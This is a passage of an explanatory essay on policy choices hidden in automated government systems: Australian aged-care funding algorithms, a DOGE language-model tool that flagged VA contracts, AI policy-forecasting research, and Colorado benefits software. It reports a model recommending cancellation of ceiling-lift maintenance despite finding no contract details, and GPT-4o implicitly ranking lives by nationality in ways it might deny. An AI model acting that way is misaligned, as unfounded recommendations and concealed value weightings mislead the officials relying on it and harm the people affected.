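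Her point is about the effects of the design, whether or not anyone set out to save money. Some rationing is unavoidable when a programme has a fixed budget. Her stronger complaint is that the government has published little evidence to explain its classifications or fees. If a minister announced that Level 4 would cover a certain share of assessed need, that would also be rationing, but Parliament could debate the share. When a formula produces the same limit, applicants can easily mistake it for a finding about how much care they need.

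The programme's underspending complicates the argument that resources were scarce. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of Parliament from the small Centre Alliance party, said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. She cited industry figures suggesting that providers could have served another 30,000 people. Rae said that the underspending occurred because providers had responded more slowly than expected, and that the government had doubled the aged-care budget since 2022. Releasing more packages would have achieved little if providers had no spare staff, but if Sharkie's figures are right, both money and staff were available and people were waiting because of how the government released the packages.

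HeadTopics also reports that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding. Many applicants are very old or ill, so it is unclear from this figure how many would have lived longer with help.

### Requests for review

Applicants who disagree with a level have 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department to reconsider it. By the middle of 2026, Aged Care Guide could report these outcomes:

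| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the 224 requests where they either affirmed or changed it. The algorithm's overall error rate could be far lower, because people who think they have been treated unfairly are much more likely to ask for a review. Errors could still be common among people who never asked, since someone with dementia and no family may not manage a written request within four weeks. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got what they wanted through a correction or a new assessment, and others may have given up.

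A review can help if the assessor recorded something wrongly. But if Joan's answers are accurate and the formula still gives her too little funding, a reviewer who must apply the same Rules may be unable to increase it.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). His report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithms' decisions, and the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated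 scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, public access to the algorithms and a way to seek review, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but without such a test he can only be describing the complaints and evidence he received. His report is strong evidence about how the department designed, explained and supervised the system, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm systematically gives people too little funding, which Open Forum raises only as a possibility.

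A direct test would not be difficult to design. Experienced clinicians could assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results. Two clinicians would assess each person, to show how often clinicians disagree. If the algorithm differed from the clinicians no more than they differed from each other, the department's case would be much stronger. If the algorithm's results were usually lower than the clinicians', the government would have to correct the formula or say openly that it was funding less than clinicians recommended.

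### Attempts to restore the override

In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced the government's first response, a three-month review of the IAT by his own department. The review's scope excluded whether people should be able to override the tool's result, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill that would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate. The bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site.

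The petition says that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The law had evidently not changed by 26 November, when a Senate committee examining Support at Home called for immediate legislation to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* says that week's final sitting day was the last of the year, so the House could not take up the bill before 2027.

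The committee's senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that the committee also blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. A wrong priority category could plausibly make someone wait longer, but a shortage of packages or staff would cause delays even with perfect scoring.

The government prefers a separate review route to letting assessors override the algorithm. In July it announced that assessors would be able to refer wrong decisions to the department, and on 16 October it announced a stronger form of review. It expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the July proposal was enough, and recommended that the staff who formally approve assessments be able to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's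 interests. The department "noted" this recommendation.

A small central team can apply one standard and spot recurring faults in the formula. But central review adds another wait, and "exceptional circumstances" might not cover an ordinary applicant whose level is one step too low. The government could instead let approving staff change the level at once, require a written reason, and have the central team check a sample of the changes. That would keep most of the consistency the department wants. Publishing the number of changes for each assessment organisation would show whether some were more generous than others.

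The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which it expects to publish and table in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

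## A language model that reviewed contracts for US veterans' services

In March 2025, a software engineer wrote rules in plain English for deciding which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could do without. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, then applied the rules to thousands of contracts. The rules were easier to read than the equations behind Australian care funding, and unlike Australian assessors, VA employees could reject the results.

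The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. VA has 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays contractors for services ranging from nursing-home care to landscaping. In February, President Trump had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia started on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. He had no background in health care or government, according to ProPublica, which published an investigation of the tool that June.

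In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia writes that when he arrived, employees were looking up contracts one at a time, contacting the people responsible and working out whether each was necessary. He thought nobody could review 90,000 contracts that way in 30 days, and told ProPublica that doing it in that time was "not really possible" even with code.

### Two passes over the opening pages

The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. That is about 2,500 words, or five pages at 500 words a page, and a contract might be a hundred pages long. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that VA was already paying for. The limit puzzled experts, because OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

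The code sent this extract to the model twice, each time with a prompt (written instructions for the model). ProPublica printed long excerpts from the prompt, and Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces them. On the first pass, the model had to extract ten details, including the supplier, the service and the total value, and write "Not found" for anything missing. On the second, it had to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. He then put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave the list to VA employees.

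### What counted as essential

Lavingia's main rules ranked services by their distance from the patient.

| Type of service | Classification in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse (level 0) | Keep |
| Necessary consultants whose work employees cannot take over (level 1) | Keep |
| Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" (level 2 and above) | Cancel |
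| Work that employees could easily take over | Cancel |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes | Cancel |
| Audits, accreditation reviews and safety inspections | Keep |

Direct patient care included examinations, treatment, medicines, the supply of medical products and the maintenance of critical equipment. One list covered work that employees could easily take over, such as call centres, recruitment, training, event planning and basic IT support. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as involving such work.

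Another list covered "soft services" that VA could cancel, including analysis of drug prices and support for initiatives such as the PACT Act, a 2022 law that extended care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. It also included "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which are routine cancer registry tasks, though few outsiders would recognise them as such. ProPublica reported that hospital staff had warned about cancelled registry contracts and that DOGE had marked one for immediate termination, though DOGE may not have used this tool to do so.

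These are policy choices. Even with every relevant record, an analyst could keep the drug-price analysis because it might save money on medicines, or cancel it because patients would not notice its absence for some time. Brandon Roberts, one of ProPublica's reporters, says in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that the prompt was based on the assumption that anyone unlike a bedside nurse was not directly involved in care. This slightly overstates how narrow the prompt was, since it also protected equipment maintenance and safety inspections. But it fairly describes how the model applied the rules, since nearly every justification for cancelling a contract mentioned "direct patient care" in some form.

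In a third of cases, the model's justification was that VA could do the work in-house. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, objected that contractors often do such work more cheaply and that moving it in-house could take employees away from patients. Lavingia accepted that some jobs might be better left to contractors and pointed out that VA had a hiring freeze. The administration also wanted to cut about 80,000 of VA's nearly 500,000 jobs. Under the prompt's criteria, the model could give this justification even if VA had no staff free to take over the work.

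The prompt included a list headed "clarifications based on past analysis errors". All three were instructions to mark more contracts as munchable, including most extensions of renovation contracts. Lavingia thought the list probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If so, the heading described a policy change as a correction of errors.

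A bias towards flagging can be reasonable in a first screening if reviewers have time to check every flagged contract properly. A needless flag then takes some of their time, while a wasteful contract that the model misses may run for years.

### Terms left to the model

The prompt did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultants" or DEI. Lavingia asked the model to protect therapies of "proven efficacy" and to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable, but he gave it no list of therapies or prices and did not tell it which contracts federal law required. The model had to fill these gaps from its training text, which was unlikely to include how many electricians a particular hospital employed. It marked a core part of VA's procurement system as "munchable".

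One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model returned "Not found" for every detail of the contract but still recommended cancelling it. The stated reason was that there was no evidence of direct clinical support, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

The excerpts from the prompt contain no instruction for contracts the model found nothing about, so the model supplied the default. Lavingia could have told it to keep such contracts or refer them to a person. Choosing a default means deciding whether it is worse to lose a service that patients need or to pay for one they do not need.

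### Errors and choices

The tool's best-known fault was a factual error. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values total about $37 billion, more than half of the $67 billion that the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) gives for all VA contracts. Adding them up would have exposed the problem, and the correct figures were in a public database. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

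Correcting the values would probably have changed few recommendations, because the criteria hardly mentioned cost. Some other faults are harder to classify.

| What the model did | Type of problem | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each | Factual error | Taking values from the public database |
| Flagged billing and compliance work as a "soft service" | Departure from the prompt, which protected such audits | Checking results against the list of exceptions |
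| Flagged ceiling-lift maintenance without any details | Missing information and an unstated default | Reading the full contract and choosing a default |
| Flagged internet service | Conflicting instructions and an undefined term | Deciding how much of what supports care counts as care |
| Flagged services on the list of easily replaced work | Policy choice written into the prompt | A decision by someone with authority over VA's services |

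A better model could have reduced the first three problems, but someone would have had to settle the last two even if the model had interpreted every contract correctly.

### One contract under different instructions

The internet contracts show how much could depend on one sentence in the prompt. The model flagged several of them, in one case on the grounds that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that employees could probably provide it. But VA cannot run without internet access, and Lavingia had told the model elsewhere in the prompt to protect IT infrastructure that directly supported patient care.

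| Instruction | Result for an internet contract |
|---|---|
| Cancel services several layers removed from patient care | Cancel |
| Keep any service that VA needs in order to treat patients | Keep |
| Cancel work that employees could easily take over | Depends on the model's guess about VA's staff |
| Cancel work only if VA has named employees who are free to take it over | Keep until VA names them |

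The first and third instructions paraphrase Lavingia's, and the other two are possible replacements. The results are what the wording implies, but a language model might not follow it, as the flagged compliance contracts show. If only the first instruction were changed, the model could still flag the internet contract as work for employees, so the prompt would have to specify which rule took priority.

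The second instruction also has a drawback. Hospitals need payroll and cleaning to treat patients, so it would protect nearly every contract and leave little to cut. An administration that wants large savings has to protect fewer contracts, and it may be entitled to do so. But the facts about the internet contract are the same under all four instructions.

### A prompt compared with a statistical weight

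A member of the public can understand a line that lists PACT Act support for cancellation. In a logistic regression, such as the one Allegheny County used to score families, the same rule would appear as a variable name and a number. Lavingia published a version of the code in late March with Musk's permission. VA contractors who saw it wrote to him asking how to avoid losing their contracts or why they had already lost them. He saw this as a benefit of transparency. DOGE dismissed him on 9 May, after he gave an interview about his work there.

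But a weight is a fixed number, so the same family data always produce the same score. Words in a prompt, such as "easily" and "critical", have no fixed value, and a newer model may interpret the same words differently. An official who approved the phrase "direct patient care" would not have known from it that the model would exclude internet access. The prompt stated some policy choices, but others depended on how the model interpreted the words.

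Besides the prompt, ProPublica's reporters had results from early runs, and Roberts told GIJN that these showed them where the tool had made mistakes. The model's written justifications also helped, but a language model generates a justification the same way it generates a recommendation, so the justification may not reveal what led to the result.

### Human review and the number of cancellations

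The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen of them that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research and another to help measure and improve nursing care. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because VA was reviewing all its contracts and might have cancelled these anyway.

VA said at the time that it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but it had already announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. A week before that announcement, it had planned to cancel about 875, according to Military Times (2025), but it dropped about 300 after public concern and further review. People therefore chose most of the early cancellations without this tool, and they also reversed many of their own choices.

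Lavingia said no contract ended without human review, and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the use of AI a "commonsense precedent". He told ProPublica that career experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials had taken part in the reviews, and that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

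But many employees told ProPublica that they could not find out who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia joined, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. These conditions may have improved by the time his list arrived, but if they had not, a flag would have been hard to overturn, no matter how many people reviewed it.

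### The inspector general's review

In June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations. In their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), they asked about the use of AI, the instructions Lavingia had received and who had approved his code.

In September 2026, the inspector general reported on 2,210 contract actions. VA had terminated 435, terminated and later reinstated 100, and never terminated the other 1,675, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). These actions came from a wider cost-cutting effort, so the 435 terminations are not a measure of how many of the tool's recommendations VA accepted.

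The inspectors found that 86% of the terminated contract actions were for consulting. The senators' letter had reported that most of more than 650 cancelled contracts seemed to provide direct services to veterans or support critical operations. The two counts cover different contracts and use different categories. A consultant who prepares a hospital for an accreditation inspection could count as consulting in one and as critical support in the other. The model's use of "direct patient care" raised much the same difficulty.

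The review confirms that human checking was already rushed in February, before the tool existed. On February 21, VA officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations even though some offices had not finished. The number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the reviews continued. The inspectors also found that VA had set up review procedures and that its contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules.

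VA's reports to Congress contained errors much like the tool's. In May 2025, the department claimed to have terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. It valued one contract at more than $21 billion that was actually worth about $74 million. A contracting official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated values, and another official blamed employees who did not know the terminology. Neither official mentioned Lavingia's tool in their explanation.

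The inspector general put the total value of the 435 terminated contract actions at about $1.1 billion. That total includes money VA had already paid and leaves out settlement costs, so it is not the amount saved. VA responded that it had saved more than $1 billion with "no negative impact whatsoever" on care and benefits.

The senators had asked for a finding about the AI tool, but Military Times does not report one. It says the inspector general made no recommendations. ProPublica's figure of at least two dozen is therefore still the best available estimate of how many flagged contracts VA later canceled.

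## AI systems that forecast and rank policy proposals

Veterans Affairs used its prompt to sort contracts it had already signed. Two research projects from 2026 instead apply language models to bills and other proposals about AI. One forecasts whether a proposal will be adopted and whom it will help or harm, and the other measures which goals the proposal's text emphasises. Legislators' staff could use either system to decide which of several hundred bills to read closely, so a policy choice built into it could affect which proposals legislators consider.

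### Forecasting adoption and effects

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, built from 1,233 official measures on AI linked to voting records, lobbying disclosures and company filings. A language model must predict whether a measure was adopted, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it affected, and whether it helped or harmed each of them. Human annotators labelled 679 cases from cited evidence. A separate language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used mainly for training. Models are trained on measures dated before 2024 and tested on later ones.

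The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on adopted measures and the accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. A model given a description of the measure and the events leading up to it scored 0.89, but a rule based only on where the measure came from scored 0.86. Only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills the team found in recent sessions of Congress had become law, so knowing that a bill is federal is nearly enough to predict that it will fail.

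Some of the remaining skill may come from recalling outcomes in the training data. The main model's training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. The written summaries also revealed the result for most American bills. When models were given only the titles of 329 US bills, their scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Le and colleagues disclose these problems and have set aside 68 forecasts to check after Congress adjourns in January 2027. For now, there is little evidence that the system can forecast the fate of a new American bill.

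A single model call covering all stakeholders at once scored 0.77 at identifying who gains and who loses, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises errors about both groups. Giving each stakeholder its own simulated agent lowered the score to 0.65, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised it only to 0.70.

The outcome of the negotiations also depended on the agents' instructions. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese participants. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An official who saw only the second set of results could mistake the effect of the instruction for a forecast of better relations.

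### What the labels count as a benefit

The human labels contain policy choices too. The benchmark's annotators coded Intel as harmed by the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel received public money, but the government later turned its grants into a stake of about 10%, and the annotators gave more weight to the loss of independence. Someone else could read the same documents and code Intel as a beneficiary.

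Le and colleagues then add up the pluses and minuses. The Act scores minus 3 on the economy because the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China responded with their own subsidies, and each response counts as a harm. Leaving out foreign losses would raise the total. American agencies also had to choose whether to count foreign losses when they priced carbon. The sum also ignores the size of each effect, so the $6.6 billion award for a factory in Arizona counts as one plus, the same as a trivial gain.

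### Multiplying the chance by the effect

An earlier system, described in an appendix, combined its forecasts into a ranking, which the benchmark does not do. Language models played stakeholders such as companies, voters and politicians, whose incentives differed and usually gave AI safety little weight. A simulated government weighted their views by electoral power and returned the probability that a proposal would be adopted. The researchers multiplied this probability by an effectiveness score they had assigned by hand.

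An invented example shows what multiplication does.

| | Chance of adoption | Effect if adopted | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Proposal B | 60% | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Multiplication puts B first, and ranking by effect puts A first. Neither order follows from the forecasts alone.

Multiplying a bill's value by its chance of passing is sensible for a legislator who has time for one bill this session and little influence over the vote. This method treats A's 20% chance as fixed, but a party leader may be able to raise it, and A overtakes B once it reaches 27%. Multiplying also assumes that a defeated bill achieves nothing. If a defeat is worth 0.15, perhaps because the debate prepares the way for a later law, A and B tie at 0.30, and A moves ahead if a defeat is worth more than that 0.15.

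Ranking proposals by effect rests on the judgment that political resistance should not count against them. That suits a campaigner planning ten years ahead, or a commission whose job is to say what would work. It can also lead a legislature to waste a session on a bill that had no chance of passing, while people go without a smaller improvement that could have passed.

The earlier system's own figures contain a further choice.

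| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in unsolicited robocalls | 82% | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in elections | 72% | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | 85% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence to train the most advanced models | 8% | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The robocall ban and the training licence have the same effectiveness score because the score reflects whether a measure supplies the missing safeguard, such as enforcement, but not how much harm the safeguard prevents. Anyone who thinks the licence would prevent just over ten times as much harm as the robocall ban should rank the licence first, even at 8%.

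The 8% also depends on assumed circumstances, much as a budget forecast depends on an assumed tax policy. In a simulated world where an AI-related attack had just hit the power grid, the licence's chance rose to 82%, which would bring its product level with the robocall ban's ordinary score. A legislator preparing for such a crisis might want to have a licensing bill ready, but one who followed the ranking would not spend time on it.

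To choose its recommendations, the system multiplied three hand-coded quantities: how much the public cared, how well a measure could be implemented and how much risk it would reduce. Le and colleagues tested this formula on 15 sets of three proposals each. Adding the quantities instead of multiplying them produced the same winner in 12 sets. The system's choice matched the most common choice of five simulated experts in 14 sets, but those experts were also language models, and the researchers say they have not compared the system with human judgement.

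### Scoring what a proposal emphasises

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score how closely a proposal's text matches five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They do no forecasting, and they leave the reader to judge whether the proposal is good.

To build the instrument, the researchers chose 91 model policies and interviewed 24 specialists. They divided the goals into 31 components, such as whistleblower protection, and defined each one. Software splits a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words and converts the passages and definitions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the passage that most closely matches each component and combines the matches using published weights.

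In the safety index, testing has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. Suppose one bill scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblower protection, another scores 40 and 90, and the two bills score the same on everything else. These two components add 22 points to the first bill's total and 19 to the second's. If the weights were swapped, they would add 13 and 26.5, and the second bill would lead.

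The specialists found the weights too abstract to criticise, so they mostly commented on the components. The researchers set the weights themselves, drawing on the interviews and on how much space the model policies gave each subject. Incident reporting took up little space in the policies, but interviewees thought it important, and the researchers gave it a weight of 15%. Carvão and colleagues describe this as a judgement call and invite users to substitute their own weights. A legislator who disagrees can therefore see what to change, which is seldom possible with a commercial product.

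Publishing the weights does not make the scores reliable, because the method detects what subject a passage concerns but not whether the passage requires, restricts or exempts it. A bill that exempts developers from safety testing could score as highly on testing as one that requires it.

The scores also bunch together. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law written to curb the power of large platforms, scores 50.31 for antitrust, and the AI part of an American defence bill scores 49.29. Few lawyers would say the two texts are almost equally concerned with competition. Carvão and colleagues argue that policies do pursue several goals at once, but they accept that the software may compress the range of scores.

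Commercial language models given the same definitions produced much sharper contrasts than the instrument did. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking both scored the Digital Markets Act at 100 for antitrust, but gave it 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy, compared with the instrument's 39.24. The researchers say that the commercial models reduce a many-sided law to its main theme. They may be right, but they had no independent human scores to show which profile was more accurate. They also ran the instrument on 883 other documents and spot-checked the results against existing subject tags, which is a reasonable check on how it sorts documents but a weak one on the size of its scores.

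The online prototype gets its scores from commercial models instead of the published method, so the weights a visitor has studied may not have produced the scores they see.

### What an accurate forecast leaves open

AI forecasters may become much better than these systems. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) reports that language models in 2024 were approaching human forecasters but had not surpassed them. Groups of models, however, had sometimes matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The paper also cites a study in which help from a language model made people's forecasts 23% more accurate. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, so the results are a poor guide to how people and machines compare in late 2026.

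However accurate a forecasting system is, someone has to choose the question it answers. Ranking bills by how likely they are to pass before the session ends favours modest bills over reforms that usually take several attempts. A minister may find it more useful to know whether a bill would pass with government support, but that forecast can be checked only if the government does support the bill.

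Whoever tests a forecasting system also has to decide which forecasts count as correct. The earlier system got 77% of 48 real decisions right. Le and colleagues scored measures that were partly adopted or still pending as halfway between success and failure, and accepted any forecast from 25% to 75% for them. A 55% forecast for an undecided measure therefore counted as correct. Leaving out undecided measures would have been just as defensible and could have given a different figure.

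The choice of outcomes can matter most, because more accurate estimates cannot make up for an outcome that was left out. In a trial extension, the earlier system estimated effects on employment, consumer safety, prices, innovation and privacy. Controls on the most advanced models did poorly on employment and innovation. The system's sample policy brief says these controls are the ones that address catastrophic risk, but catastrophic risk was not among the five outcomes.

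Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts may influence decision-makers and so become self-fulfilling. If party managers drop every bill given less than a 10% chance of passing, those bills will fail and the forecaster's record will improve.

### Trade-offs that language models supply themselves

A model's answer may imply a weighting of one group's interests against another's even when the prompt does not specify one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weightings by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries. They gave each outcome a number, called a utility, so that the differences between utilities matched how often a model preferred one outcome to another. If a model is as likely to choose to save one person in country X as ten in country Y, its implied exchange rate is ten people in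 Y to one in X.

Larger models made more consistent choices, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had something like a value system. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. No developer had announced such a ranking, and the model might well have denied it if asked directly.

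The main criticism is that the method may create part of what it measures. A model that must choose between two lives cannot answer that they matter equally, so a slight bias in how it breaks ties can look like a moral preference. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, which controls for a bias toward the first option but not for every effect of wording. A later paper, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), found that the cultural preferences models expressed were unstable across formats and changed erratically in response to prompts meant to steer them.

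Policy forecasts show similar instability. In their smallest test, Le and colleagues repeated the same inputs with settings meant to remove randomness, and a fifth of the predictions changed. Adding a fuller description of each stakeholder's interests raised one model's score from 0.64 to 0.70 and lowered another's from 0.61 to 0.45.

The exchange rates are therefore good evidence of how a model answered one kind of question, but weak evidence of how it would divide a health budget. An agency that leaves the weighting to the model still takes a risk, because the weighting could change with the phrasing of the request. An agency that wants lives to count equally should say so in the instructions, then test whether changing only the nationality in some cases changes the ranking.

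## Why the choices stayed hidden, and who was entitled to make them

When an agency lets a language model weigh one group's interests against another's, perhaps nobody at the agency has decided how much weight each should get. In most of the earlier cases somebody did decide, but the people affected often could not tell who, or whom to ask for a change.

| Case | Choice | Who made it | Who could see it | Who could change it |
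|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price of carbon | The discount rate, and whose losses count | An interagency working group, later the EPA | Readers of the technical documents | Each new administration |
| Official forecasts | Which policies to assume | The Senate Budget Committee's chairman; British ministers | Readers of the notes and detailed tables | Congress; British ministers |
| Allegheny County's risk score | One score per household, and records that never expire | The developers and the county | Readers of the county's reports, but not every screener or parent | The county |
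| Australian home care | The weight of each factor, and no override of the funding level | The department and the government | Assessors knew about the override; the public could not see the weights for most of the first year | The government, which wrote the Rules, or Parliament |
| Veterans' contracts | Which services count as essential | One DOGE engineer, and the model where his wording was vague | DOGE at first, then anyone who read the published code | DOGE; VA staff could only reject results |
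| Forecasts of AI policy | Which effects count, and how to combine them with the chance of adoption | The researchers | Readers of the papers | The researchers, or users who apply their own formula |

Secrecy only partly explains why these choices stayed hidden, because outsiders with enough time could read about most of them. The weights in the Australian formula are the main exception.

### Four ways to stay hidden

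A choice goes unnoticed when the people who build a model do not realise they are making one. The hospital software's spending target is probably one example. The VA prompt had no instruction for contracts about which the model found nothing, and this also seems to have been an oversight.

A policy choice stays hidden when the responsible body leaves it to a supplier or an analyst without finding out what the choice is. For example, a hospital that buys a ranking of patients also adopts the supplier's view of who should come first.

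Other choices are published, but the figure people repeat doesn't show them. They include Stern's 0.1%, the discount rate behind the $190-a-tonne estimate, the Senate's baseline and Britain's planned fuel-duty rises. Few people who hear the figure will know that these choices were made.

None of the six cases provides evidence that somebody knew about a choice and tried to hide it. The Australian emails come closest, because officials described the loss of the override so mildly, but the same officials were preparing to announce the restriction to the assessment organisations. The blacked-out passages are not evidence either way, since agencies routinely withhold legal advice.

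A choice can be hidden from different people in different ways. Allegheny County's list of variables was public, but some of its own screeners were unfamiliar with it. Publication also cannot reveal a choice that nobody has noticed, because nobody knows to write it down.

### Programmers who changed benefit rules

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) examined software that American states use to decide who receives public benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law. Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify.

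The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in 2005, but the programmers took about two years to correct it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered false data to get the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the faults. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

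Citron blames the translation of law into code. Programmers rarely know benefits policy, and they prefer questions with a yes-or-no answer. Federal law at the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer could easily encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. She reports that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

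Colorado's 900 rules were mostly errors rather than policy choices, because the code departed from what the law already specified. They had the effect of new policy, though no one had decided on it. The Massachusetts officials did make a policy choice, based partly on the cost of programming. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article, also attributes wrong rules in benefits software to mistakes or inattention more often than to malice or intent.

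Hiring outsiders was also only part of the problem. In Colorado, state employees wrote the rules, and a private company, EDS, built the part of the system that processed them. Caseworkers reviewed the results before they became final. Citron thinks this review did little good because people tend to trust computers, and she cites engineering research on that habit. But the false data suggest that caseworkers noticed many of the errors and had no proper way to correct them.

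In Colorado, a lawyer could at least compare the code with the law. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, distinguish software that applies an existing rule from software that develops a rule by finding patterns in data. Allegheny County's tool does the second, so there was no earlier text setting out how much an old jail record should count. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive tools seem to "remove politics from policymaking" because the most accurate prediction looks like an objective basis for a decision.

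The translation problem remains. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 workshop where participants discussed research that traced many legal failings in software to developers who did not know or understand their obligations. Some agencies now hope to do without programmers. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) mentions a state that claims its AI system "taught itself" all the eligibility rules. If so, nobody wrote down the rules as the system applies them, and a lawyer has much less to compare with the law.

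### Policy presented as science

*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) argues that agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to their limits on toxic substances to avoid answering for the underlying policy decisions. A study can estimate how many extra cancers a chemical causes at a given dose, but deciding how many are acceptable is a policy decision.

American courts give agencies a reason to present policy choices as science. Judges defer most to an agency when it is working at the frontiers of science, so a limit defended as a scientific finding is safer in court than one defended as a judgement about acceptable risk.

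Resources' *What the Science Says* describes Carol Browner, who ran the EPA under President Clinton, telling Congress that her proposed air-quality standards merely reflected "the science". Her opponents replied by quoting scientists who disagreed, so a debate about how much protection was worth its cost became one about whose experts were right. When the EPA decided in 2026 to stop pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, it used uncertainty to present a policy choice as a scientific matter, much as Browner had done by claiming certainty.

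The diagnosis has support outside the environmental movement. Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. His title, *The Reverse Science Charade*, refers to the opposite danger, that an agency could present a question as one of policy when evidence could answer it. British modellers would have done this if they had let ministers choose how severe Omicron was.

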